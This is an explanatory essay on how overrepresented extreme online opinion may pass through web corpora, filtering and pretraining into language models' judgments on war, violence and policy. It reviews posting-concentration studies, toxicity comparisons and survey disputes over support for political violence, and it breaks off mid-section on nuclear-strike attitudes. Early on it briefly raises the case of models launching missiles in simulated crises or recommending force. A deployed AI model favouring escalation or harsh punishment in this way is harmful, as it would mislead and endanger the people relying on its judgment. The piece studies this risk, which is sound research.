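# Extreme online opinion in training data and its effect on language models' judgments of war, violence and policy

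## How opinions become training text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model gets most of its abilities from its corpus, the text developers train it on, and most of that text comes from the public web. The web contains a lot of political argument, and the people who write it are not a random sample of the public.

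This gives rise to a worry about how the models judge war, violence and policy. If angry and uncompromising people write more than their share of the text, the models may reproduce their opinions, and may recommend force or harsh punishment more readily than most people would. The worry is plausible, but it consists of four separate claims and holds only if all four do:

1. Extreme opinion takes up a larger share of what people write online than of what the public thinks.
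2. That writing survives into the corpus, past the crawlers that collect web pages and the filters that discard most of them.
3. The model absorbs it, in the sense that the model's own answers move towards the overrepresented opinions.
4. The shift shows in judgments with consequences, such as whether to strike an adversary in a simulated crisis or how severely to punish an offender.

Each link can fail independently of the others. The first fails if heavy posters have the same mix of opinions as other people. The second fails if crawlers never reach the sites where the extreme posts are, or if a quality filter (a classifier that decides which web pages to keep for training) removes those posts. The third fails if the model learns to associate extreme text with certain kinds of writers and sites, and answers ordinary questions differently. The fourth fails if a model that gives a hawkish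 answer to a survey question still chooses restraint in a crisis simulation.

A bad result at the end of the chain also does not prove the earlier links. A model may launch missiles in a war game because of thrillers or military history in its training text, or because of how the game is worded. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that internet users shape a model's opinions by writing the training text, crowdworkers by giving feedback on its answers, and designers by making choices of their own. The chain above includes only the internet users.

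### From web page to assistant

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes the model as a conditional distribution p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}). This distribution assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far (the context). To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

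Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs documents from the corpus through the model, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that, after a certain stretch of text, a fraction q of the documents continue with "yes" and the rest with "no". If the model gives "yes" probability p, its average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Pretraining therefore moves the model's probabilities in each context towards the frequencies in the text. The penalty does not favor an answer for being true, moderate or the one most people would give.

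*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines how closely models follow frequency when their corpus contradicts itself. Its small models were trained on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from the length of the strings. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0%. These models are tiny by commercial standards, mathematical problems differ from political opinions, and the correct solution was somewhat favored over one false rule of a different design. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect pretraining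 to filter out a wrong view that is internally consistent.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a forum thread, it writes more of the thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that to do this well, the model has to represent the participants, including their goals, styles and tempers. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers set up dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model's parameters to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want, partly by rewarding replies that raters prefer.

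Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters a model has already learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that if developers form the assistant out of fragments of many speakers, its values come from whatever those fragments contain. Some evidence suggests that this raw material forms early and lasts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for four character traits could be located within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and that post-training changes how the traits show without erasing the directions. Political opinions may not form and persist as these traits do.

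### Four kinds of skew

The phrase "extreme online opinion" runs together several things that call for different measurements.

Directional skew means that one side of an issue makes up a larger share of the text than of the population. Suppose a country is evenly split on whether to send weapons to an ally, but 70 of every 100 posts on the subject are against it. The text would be skewed even if all of those posts were mild and well argued.

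Extremity skew means that strong positions on any side appear more often in the text than in the population. Suppose one person in ten wants to bomb a neighboring state at once, one in ten wants to abolish the army, and the other eight want something in between. If the two smaller groups each write four in ten of the posts online, the text leans neither way, but only two posts in ten come from the eight in ten people in the middle.

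Toxicity classifiers score how rude or disrespectful the wording of a text is, so they can miss an extreme proposal that is phrased politely, such as "We respectfully recommend a nuclear first strike." They can also flag a mild opinion because it is phrased rudely, such as "Only an idiot would object to paying ten cents more for the bus."

In performative expression, a person tells an audience something stronger than, or different from, what they would say privately. For example, someone might write "Flatten the whole city" under a war video, get two hundred likes, and tell a pollster the next evening that a ceasefire would be best. A model can learn the comment as written, but the comment is a poor record of the person's opinion.

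Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A filter against insults would delete the remark about the bus fare and keep the memorandum about the first strike. Counting posts for and against would reveal no problem in the case of the bombers and the abolishers. Performative expression does not show in the text, so to detect it a researcher needs to know what the same people say elsewhere, for instance in an anonymous survey. These distinctions matter when reading results about "harmful" output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) measured harm with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million comments that people had labelled for offensive content. A lower Detoxify score means that the wording is less offensive, but the text may still recommend the same policies.

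### A group's share of the corpus

How much of a corpus comes from a given group depends on three quantities. Let p_k be the share of the population that belongs to group k, r_k the number of words that each member posts, and s_k the chance that a word of theirs survives into the corpus. The group's share of the corpus is then

c_k = p_k r_k s_k / Σ_j p_j r_j s_j

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups. Take a group that makes up 5% of the population and posts 20 times as much per person as everyone else. If all text has the same chance of survival, the group contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit against 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from the rest, and supplies 1/1.95, or 51%, of the text. If filters keep its text half as often as other text, the share falls to 0.5/1.45, or 34%. That is still almost seven times the group's share of the population. To bring it back to 5%, the filters would have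 to keep the group's words one-twentieth as often as other people's.

Only the ratios between groups matter, since any loss that hits all text equally cancels out. This is important because the losses are large. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started from 1.6 trillion tokens of crawled web text, and simple cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates left them with 200 billion, an eighth. By itself this cut tells us nothing about skew. What counts is whether some kinds of text fare worse than others, and they do, though not always in the direction one might expect. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the cleaned corpus. One widely used quality filter, which selects for educational value, brought them down to 4.4%. Another, which selects text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations, raised them to 12.4%. In the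 example above, a filter that kept the prolific group's words one and a half times as often as other people's would lift its share from 51% to 61%. (Comment sections are a type of page and not a group of people, so the figures from Wettig and colleagues show only how far s can move in either direction.)

A prolific group skews the opinions in the text only if its opinions differ from other people's, however much it posts. Suppose 80% of the group favor a military strike and 30% of everyone else do. Support among the public is then 32.5%. If everyone writes about the strike in proportion to their other posts, support is 56% in the unfiltered text and 47% after the filter that halves the survival rate of the group's text. A developer who knew the true proportions from a representative survey (one whose sample matches the whole population) could in principle reweight the text to match them.

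### Why a frequent opinion need not become the answer

A language model predicts the next token from the context, which often shows who is writing. So an opinion that makes up 51% of the text (c_k = 51%) won't necessarily make up 51% of the model's answers.

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors accept one set of propositions, B-type authors accept another, and O-type authors accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Although the encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, most of the articles the network generated were coherent, with 31% consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author. A simple linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state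 at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the initial internal state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type. The network had learned which propositions each type of author accepts, although no article was labelled with its author.

For a model that predicted its corpus perfectly, one could write this as

P(answer | context) = Σ_k P(k | context) × P(answer | k, context)

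where P(k | context), the probability that a member of group k is writing, is proportional to c_k × P(context | k). The corpus share is thus only a starting point, and the context revises it. Return to the group with 51% of the text. If a sober, questionnaire-like context is ten times rarer in the group's writing than in other people's, the group's weight in the answer falls to about 10%. If the context looks like a flame war and is ten times more common in the group's writing, the weight rises to about 91%. The same corpus and the same model yield very different opinions.

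Real models don't follow this pattern as neatly, but they do pick up such cues. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o comments by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. From comments in non-political categories alone, GPT-4o predicted a user's side with an F1 score of 0.80 (F1 is a measure of accuracy, and chance here is 0.5). This score covers only the texts on which the model reported the most confidence.

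A model may be able to identify a writer's political side without that information affecting what it writes. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested whether it has an effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta. Tam trained a classifier on the model's internal activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction that separates the parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, this direction ranks them correctly about 94% of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right for only 64% of tweets. Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed the phrase "Medicare for All would". The model called the health insurance plan "more equitable and effective" when pushed one way and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. The pushes did not produce opposing views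 on every prompt. On the repeal of Obamacare, both produced opposition, in different styles.

The source of a text is also a cue. Gao and colleagues note that people judge a text by its source, whereas standard pretraining treats every document alike. For most of one model's pretraining, they put the web address in front of each document. Adding Wikipedia's address before the prompt sharply lowered this model's toxicity scores, and it also lowered those of a model with ordinary training, though by less. On a test of common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% when the prompt followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed that of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive posts.

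A model can partly keep speakers and places apart. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models answer economic survey questions as members of different groups. The models reproduced the pattern of which groups differ most, but the differences were only about 70% as large as the real ones. Some of what one group writes seems to affect the models' answers for another.

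Some contexts, however, reveal little about the writer. A bare question such as "Should the country strike first?" could come from almost anyone, so P(context | k) is about the same for every group, and the answer reflects each group's share of the corpus nearly unchanged. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a finding that would fit this. Across policy issues, a base model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those of the documents in its pretraining corpus (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.99). The correlation does not show whether the corpus differs from the public.

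Repetition may also outweigh a model's learned preference for some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people and places. Most of the models favored claims from a government office or a newspaper over those from a private person or a social media user. When the social media claim appeared twice, even from the same user, all of them switched to it. The experiment tested factual claims rather than opinions, and it repeated them in the prompt, so it does not show that repetition during pretraining has the same effect.

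Even without other context, a question reaches an assistant in a dialogue format, and post-training teaches the assistant to answer in a particular way in that format. How much of the training corpus's mix of opinions remains in the answers depends on which of the corpus's many speakers that way of answering resembles.

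## Who posts online and how they differ from the public

The first step in the argument is that extreme opinion is overrepresented online. Testing this requires a survey of the general population, because even a million comments can't show whether the opinions in them are unusual. The most informative studies therefore begin with a survey and then look at what the respondents post, or ask them to write something.

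### A small share of users writes most of the text

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) found that 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics, a figure often repeated in writing on this subject. Pew, an American polling organization, took 2,427 adults with public accounts from a nationally representative survey and collected all of their tweets from June 2018 to June 2019. Of the more than 1.1 million tweets collected, 13% mentioned national politics.

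The study counted a tweet as political only if it mentioned a national politician, party or institution, an ideological group, or an activity such as voting. A reply wishing a member of Congress a happy birthday therefore counted, while a tweet demanding air strikes on another country counted only if it also mentioned one of these. A tenth of the sample is only about 240 people, so a few very active accounts could shift the detailed results.

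The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* attributes over 90% of "political content online" to 10% of users, but Pew studied only Twitter users in the United States. Social Media Today reports a different Pew finding that is easy to confuse with this one, that about 25% of American users produced about 97% of all tweets, political or not. Original tweets made up only 14% of what that top quarter posted.

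In a later study, Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed Twitter users in May 2021 and collected their tweets from the preceding year. According to Engadget's *A third of tweets from US adults are political, Pew study finds*, nearly a third of the tweets were political, including more than 40% of retweets and quote tweets but only 8% of original tweets. Pew had changed its method since the earlier study, so the rise from 13% is hard to interpret. A retweet repeats somebody else's words, so the busiest political accounts may add much less new text than their number of tweets suggests.

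Outside the United States, too, a small share of users writes most posts. *Census of Twitter users* found that in South Korea, 10% of users posted 80% of the content and more than half posted almost nothing.

The concentration of posts among busy accounts determines whose opinions a collection of text represents, though it doesn't by itself skew those opinions. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* compares ways of finding accounts that discuss an election. Over 65% of the accounts found by sampling tweets and looking up who wrote them had more than 100 political tweets, compared with 12% or fewer of the accounts sampled directly. A training corpus also samples text rather than people, so it too leans towards busy accounts.

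Another popular figure, that 3% of Reddit accounts produce 33% of the content, comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored most of the English ones with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google that rates severe toxicity from 0 to 1. They called an account abusive if it had posted even one comment above 0.9. Such accounts made up 3.1% of the total and wrote 33.3% of all comments, counting those on any subject and in any tone. Toxic comments were 0.8% of the content, or about one in forty of the comments from abusive accounts, though readers can easily take the popular figure to mean that a third of Reddit is toxic.

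In the corpus formula above, r is about 16 times as high for these accounts as for the others. Part of that ratio follows from the definition, because a single comment scoring above 0.9 makes an account abusive, and an account that posts more has more chances to post one. About one comment in a thousand scored above 0.9. If every comment by every user carried that same risk, an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance of counting as abusive and an account with ten comments a 1% chance, even though both users were equally rude. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a small hostile faction dominates Reddit. Kumar and colleagues also found that 71% of the abusive accounts had posted only a handful of toxic comments each, and that these comments made up 71% of all toxic comments.

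The 3% figure also depends on the cutoff. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same data and found that 13.9% of accounts had posted at least one comment scoring above 0.8, and 33.1% at least one scoring above 0.5.

### Frequent posters hold stronger opinions

Pew's 2019 study shows a difference in opinion between people who post about politics and people who don't. The survey asked respondents what they thought of Donald Trump, then in his first term as president.

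| View of Trump | Share of US public | Share of Twitter users | Share of political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Milder view, either way | at most 23% | 26% | 3% |
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |

Twitter users were slightly less likely than the public to hold a strong view of Trump (70%, against 77% of all adults). Political tweets still had an extremity skew because users with milder views, who were a quarter of all users, wrote only 3% of them. The tweets also had a directional skew. Strong disapprovers outnumbered strong approvers by 1.7 to 1 in the public, but wrote 2.9 times as many political tweets.

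However, a strong opinion of a president is hardly extreme when 77% of the country holds one. Pew also did not classify what the tweets argued, so the table describes only the people who wrote them.

The same study also found that the more ideological members of each party devoted more of their tweets to national politics. The share was 25% among Republicans who called themselves conservative and 9% among other Republicans, compared with 17% among liberal Democrats and 5% among other Democrats. People who tweeted about politics also felt more hostile to the other side. When Pew asked partisans to rate the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, 51% of the Republicans who tweeted about politics gave Democrats less than 25 degrees, compared with about a third of the Republicans on Twitter who didn't. Age made a larger difference than party or ideology. Users aged 50 and over were about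 a quarter of the sample and wrote 73% of the political tweets, while those under 30 were 30% and wrote 4%.

*The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, by Kim, Guess and colleagues, examined opinions on policy using three national surveys, one of which was the 2016 American National Election Study. About a third of that study's respondents said they had posted about a political issue on Facebook or Twitter in the past year. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most conservative, and measured the distance between the average Republican and the average Democrat. On immigration, the distance was 0.14 among people who hadn't posted and 0.29 among people who had. On abortion it was 0.24 and 0.32, and on Barack Obama's health care law 0.42 and 0.53. Democrats who posted were 0.09 more favorable to immigration than other Democrats, and Republicans who posted were 0.05 more opposed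 to it than other Republicans. In all three surveys, people who commented were more interested in politics and more likely to be strong partisans.

This is better evidence for the first link than any count of rude words, because it concerns what people want the government to do. But it doesn't quite show that posters hold extreme positions. If there were only two positions on immigration, both mild, and posters agreed with their own party more reliably than other people do, the parties would be further apart among posters even though nobody held an extreme view. The surveys also don't show whether polarized people choose to post or posting polarizes them. This doesn't matter for a corpus, since the text comes from more polarized people either way.

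These questions were about domestic policy. People may divide differently over war and political violence, and the next section covers surveys on those subjects.

### Facebook comments against a national sample

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much the wording of online comments differs from what people would write if everyone took part. They collected 6,485,910 comments on 11,305 posts that 33 news outlets had put on Facebook between October 6 and 16, 2018. A few weeks later, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,200 Americans, matched and weighted to resemble the national population. Each respondent saw three of the posts, chosen at random, with high-activity posts more likely to be picked. Respondents said whether they would comment and what they would write. Those who wouldn't comment still had to say what they would write if forced to.

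This gave the researchers 6,567 survey comments to compare with 1,188,454 real ones on the same posts, about 457 in all. They scored both sets with Perspective's general toxicity scale, which predicts what share of readers would call a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The real comments averaged 0.330 and the survey comments 0.186. The real average is 77% higher, but that doesn't mean 77% more of the comments were toxic. The average across all 6.5 million comments was 0.30, so the posts in the comparison drew somewhat more toxic comments than the rest.

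Real comments were much more toxic even on posts that had nothing to do with the approaching midterm elections or the bitter fight over Brett Kavanaugh, whom the Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 6. The news that month therefore doesn't explain the difference. Low-effort answers such as "no comment" explain little of it, since dropping every comment of one or two words only shrank the gap from 0.143 to 0.123.

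The differences between outlets were even larger. Average toxicity ranged from 0.19 on the BBC's page to 0.37 on the page of Daily Kos, a liberal site. Breitbart, a conservative site, averaged 0.35. Comments were more toxic for outlets with audiences at either end of the political spectrum than for those with audiences in the middle, and they were no more toxic for conservative outlets than for liberal ones. The sites a corpus draws comments from could therefore matter as much as the number of comments it includes.

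Countries probably differ as well. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility…*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. Users reported more political hostility in countries with greater economic inequality and weaker democracy. The study did not score posts, but its result is a reason not to assume that American averages hold for text in other languages.

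Popular comments were somewhat more toxic than unpopular ones. The number of likes rose with toxicity up to about the 80th percentile, a score of 0.53, and then fell. A comment at that level is inflammatory but contains less swearing than the most toxic ones. The pattern was strongest on partisan pages, especially liberal ones. People learn from likes what kind of comment gets a response, although likes don't add copies of a comment to a corpus.

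All these results concern toxicity, which is a poor proxy for extremity. In examples from Kim and colleagues, the classifier scored "Should of been sterilized" at about 0.5 and "Disgusting..." at about 0.75, although the first comment endorses forced sterilization and the second expresses a feeling. They state that their findings apply to disrespectful wording and not to antidemocratic or intolerant attitudes. The gap of 0.143 therefore doesn't measure how much more common extreme proposals are on Facebook than in the public's views.

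### Harsher people, or harsher moments?

The gap could have three causes. Commenters may be harsher people than the rest of the public, they may comment on the subjects and at the moments that make them harshest, or they may write more harshly for an audience than they would for a pollster. A language model trained on the comments gets the same text in each case. That text records the real attitudes of an unusual group if commenters are harsher people, but it misrepresents even the people who wrote it if the harshness comes from the subject, the moment or the audience.

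An appendix table by Kim and colleagues allows a rough division. Each figure below is how much more toxic real Facebook comments are, on average, than survey comments.

| Survey comments by | All posts together | Within the same post |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.143 | 0.107 |
| Daily commenters only | 0.110 | 0.073 |

Comparing comments on the same post removes about a quarter of the gap between survey comments and real Facebook comments, because Facebook users comment more on the posts that provoke the harshest comments, while the survey spread its respondents more evenly. Keeping only the survey comments from people who say they post about politics on Facebook at least once a day removes another quarter. The remaining half, 0.073, is the difference between these self-described daily commenters and real commenters on the same post.

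Performance doesn't account for all of that half. The survey counts every daily commenter equally, but the busiest of them write more of the comments on Facebook and may be harsher than the rest. People also misjudge how often they post. Respondents may have toned down their language for the researchers, and the survey can't reproduce the heat of a live argument. Some of the Facebook comments may also have come from automated accounts, which the researchers couldn't screen out.

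Online comments are probably harsher partly because of when people choose to post. Respondents who said they would definitely comment on a post wrote comments with an average harshness of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for those who definitely wouldn't. On the same post, the difference was 0.080, about twice the difference between people who comment daily and people who never do (0.042). Willingness to comment on a given post therefore predicts harsh wording better than habit does, but it also partly reflects what kind of person someone is, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the moment. If someone reads fifty news stories calmly and replies only to the one that infuriates them, a crawler can collect only the furious reply.

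Hostility also affects who takes part in a discussion. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 American Reddit users and randomly assigned them to six private forums. The forums hosted discussions of 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024, and participants filled in weekly surveys. This design let the researchers study members who never commented, who would be missing from a dataset of comments. In total, 331 participants wrote 5,819 comments.

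Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to write nothing. But among those who did write, people who perceived more toxicity wrote more, as did men, people more interested in politics, and people who thought their own views were far from the group's. The forums were mild by Reddit's standards and their members were mostly liberal, so the results might differ in a more divided forum.

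The researchers also tried to even out participation. In two of the forums, they paid members $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, which somewhat narrowed the gap between heavy and light posters. In two others, reminders to stay civil had no detectable effect. If payment only partly persuades the majority who rarely post to write more, the imbalance in online text is unlikely to go away by itself.

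### Writing for an audience

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that people write more toxic comments after reading very toxic ones, but not after reading typical ones. For a random half of the posts, respondents saw the two most-liked Facebook comments before writing their own. When they saw the most toxic of these (scores around 0.9), their own comments had an average toxicity of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for people who saw the same posts without comments. This difference comes from the far end of a fitted curve, where there are few posts, and a straight-line fit to the same data puts the increase at about 0.06. Averaged over all posts, seeing comments had no significant effect, and it never made people more willing to comment.

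In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2022) tested the popular idea that people turn nasty online because human psychology evolved for meeting face to face, and found little support for it. People who were hostile in political discussions online reported being hostile offline too. The difference is that many more strangers can see their hostility online.

The forum experiment provides a small check that doesn't rely on self-reports. With participants' consent, Oswald and colleagues collected 62,981 comments that the participants had written elsewhere on Reddit. These averaged 0.14 on Perspective's scale, compared with 0.11 for comments inside the private forums. The tone differed only a little, even though researchers were watching the private forums and all the topics there were political. Together with Bor and Petersen's result, this suggests that most of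 the excess hostility online comes from people who are hostile anyway.

The psychologist William Brady contacted people on Twitter around the time they posted and asked how much moral outrage they felt. Other people who read the same messages inferred more outrage than the authors reported, and those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated it more. The authors may have written more angrily than they felt, or the readers may have misread them, and the comparison can't show which. Either way, a reader who has only the words infers more outrage than the author would report, and a language model in pretraining has only the words. Toxicity scores may share this problem, because they predict how observers would judge a comment, not what its author felt.

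This evidence does not show whether people post more extreme positions than they hold. A direct test would compare what someone posts about, say, a missile strike with the same person's answer in an anonymous survey. Pew and Oswald et al. both linked survey answers to the same people's posts, but Pew did not code the views in the tweets, and Oswald et al. analyzed how much people wrote and how toxic it was. The case that people exaggerate their policy opinions for an audience therefore rests on analogy with tone and outrage, where the evidence is mixed.

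Such a test would be hard to interpret, because survey answers can misstate private opinion too. People may give a pollster a more respectable answer than the honest one they would give their friends. When someone's post and survey answer disagree, it isn't obvious which is closer to what they believe.

### The minority that looks like a majority

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) review much of this research in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*. They argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline, and that this produces pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others around them think. Van Bavel describes the online world as "a warped image created by a very small group of highly active users" in the newspaper essay *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*

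That description fits the evidence on political posting on Twitter well, but it fits the evidence on hostile wording less well. In the Facebook study, hostility averaged 0.18 in survey comments by people who never post about politics and 0.22 in those by daily commenters. That difference is small compared with the gap between either group and real comments, which averaged 0.33. On Reddit, most of the toxic accounts offended only occasionally. Hostile text online therefore comes from many ordinary people who are sometimes hostile, as well as from a few very active and very hostile people.

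The public, however, greatly overestimates how many people post hostile content. Lee, Neumann and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 1,090 Americans. They gave participants Kumar and colleagues' definition of a toxic comment and asked what percentage of Reddit accounts had posted one. The average guess was about 43%, and the measured figure was 3.1%. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, whereas an earlier study had found 8.5%.

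Misunderstanding the definition of "toxic" doesn't explain the overestimates. In the second study, 185 people sorted 20 real comments into toxic and not toxic, and their answers closely matched the classifier's. All but eight still overestimated the number of toxic accounts. The size of the error depends on the cutoff, though. If a single comment scoring above 0.5 makes an account toxic, the true figure is 33% and the guesses are only moderately too high.

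In the first study, participants guessed that 38% of accounts had posted something toxic, more than ten times the true share. They also guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, which is close to the true 33%. The difference between how many such accounts there are and how much they write bears directly on language models. In the third study, people who learned the real numbers felt better and saw less moral decline in the country, but they became no less cynical and no more trusting in general.

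Pretraining pushes a model towards the same kind of error, because the training loss is calculated per token, not per person. A thousand comments from one account weigh as much as a thousand similar comments from a thousand accounts. A model could still learn how many people hold a view from text that reports it, such as an article about an opinion poll, but not from the comments themselves.

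## Support for war and political violence in surveys and online

Polls are an uncertain guide to public support for political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that published survey estimates of the share of Americans who support it range from 8% to 40%. The median of the earlier estimates it collects is 18.5%, and the median of its own is 2.9%. Whether online text exaggerates support for violence depends on which median is closer to the truth. If one in ten posts about a political killing endorsed it, that would be more than three times the public's support by the lower median, but only about half of it by the higher one.

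### How many people support political violence?

In a widely reported survey question, the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason ask respondents how much they feel their own party is justified in using violence to advance its political goals. The five answers range from "not at all" to "a great deal", and the published figures for support include every answer except the first.

Westwood and colleagues identified two problems with this measure. People picture different acts when they read the word "violence". Also, four of the five answers count as support, so a respondent who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence but 31% of the sample answered at random, the survey would report 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8% support. A language model that chose answers at random would likewise appear to support violence 80% of the time.

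To avoid the first problem, the researchers described a single act in detail. In an experiment that began two days after the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, respondents read a news story about a driver who had hit supporters of the other party. In two later experiments, the story was about an invented political murder in Iowa. The researchers then asked respondents to name the state where the event took place and counted those who couldn't, between 19% and 31% of each sample, as disengaged.

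In the last of these experiments, the same 1,863 Democrats and Republicans from YouGov's panel answered both the general question and the questions about the murder, so the answers can be compared directly.

| Answer | Engaged respondents | Disengaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by my own party is justified (general question) | 19% | 41% |
| The shooter was justified | 5.9% | 28% |
| I support what the shooter did | 2.9% | 26% |
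| The shooter should not face charges | 2.7% | 15% |

Excluding disengaged respondents lowers support for political violence on the general question only from 23% to 19%. Among engaged respondents, asking about a specific murder instead lowers it from 19% to 5.9%. Vague wording therefore seems to affect the result more than inattention does. But the second drop partly reflects real opinion, since someone can sincerely accept a brawl and condemn a murder.

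Kalmoe and Mason replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that their book had already shown how much question wording matters. The share of respondents giving violent answers ranged from 1%, when asked whether they had been physically aggressive in politics, to 80%, when asked whether they approved of the violence of the American Revolution. Kalmoe and Mason also objected to the attention test, arguing that the state is a minor detail in a 100-word story and that aggressive people are more likely both to miss it and to endorse violence sincerely. If so, excluding everyone who fails the test would exclude real supporters.

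This objection has some merit. If the disengaged respondents had all answered at random, about half of them would have called the shooter justified, since the question offered only yes or no. Only 28% did, so at least some of them were probably paying attention. Westwood and colleagues had calculated that, without any assumptions about this group's real views, public support for the murder could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. If at most a fifth of the group supports it, the upper limit falls to 6.9%.

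In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood and colleagues pointed to follow-up questions in the book, where people who endorsed "violence" meant anything from property crime to assault, and some named acts that weren't violent. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood later accepted that dropping people who fail an attention test can bias a survey, but their corrected method still produced lower estimates than the published ones. Support for political murder is therefore probably a few percent, but there is no single figure for "support for political violence" to compare a model against.

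Vague survey questions still produce alarming headlines. In November 2025, POLITICO reported that 24% of people thought violence is sometimes justified. Anyone who approves of the American Revolution could truthfully agree with that. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State University's institute IDEA, describes a survey in which Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask people follow-up questions. Far fewer of them endorsed violence than recent polls had suggested. In an article for TribLive, Kennedy attributes the high figures to confusion over phrases such as "use of force", which respondents might not read as violence.

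Another survey, *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, defined "force or violence" for its nationally representative sample as physical force that could cause pain or injury. It then asked about its use for 20 specific objectives, such as stopping police violence. These questions are clearer than the general one, but the definition still covers both a shove and a shooting.

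In the nationally representative survey reported in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, most respondents rejected violence outright, and support for it was most common at the political and ideological extremes. People who post about politics are more ideological than other people, so they may also be more accepting of violence. This inference combines surveys of different people, and the size of any difference is unknown.

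### What each party believes about the other

Partisans greatly overestimate the other side's support for violence. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported partisan violence and how much the average member of the other party did. Their guesses about the other party were 245% to 442% above the true levels, and the two parties were equally wrong. More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States* describes a similar result from October 2020. At least 96% of each party rejected physical attacks on opponents even if their own candidate claimed that the election had been stolen, but each party believed that about half of the other would support such attacks.

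When Mernyk and colleagues told people the true figures, their own support for violence fell, and their willingness to take part in it remained lower a month later. Later studies cast doubt on whether such corrections work in general. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found no effect when people also received competing information. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reported experiments with 2,846 people that found no consistent effect on support for partisan violence, but the experiments corrected beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, not beliefs about violence.

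The belief could reach a model through its training data, whether or not it is easy to correct. People write about their opponents as well as themselves, and a post accusing the other party of wanting bloodshed shows only what its writer believes. A model trained on many such posts might overestimate how violent each party is, even if none of the posts endorsed violence. The experiments above tested people, not models, so this remains a hypothesis.

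### When the public approves a nuclear strike

Few people condone political murder, but many approve of killing foreign civilians in war. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), a survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Their answers depended mostly on the weapons' military usefulness.

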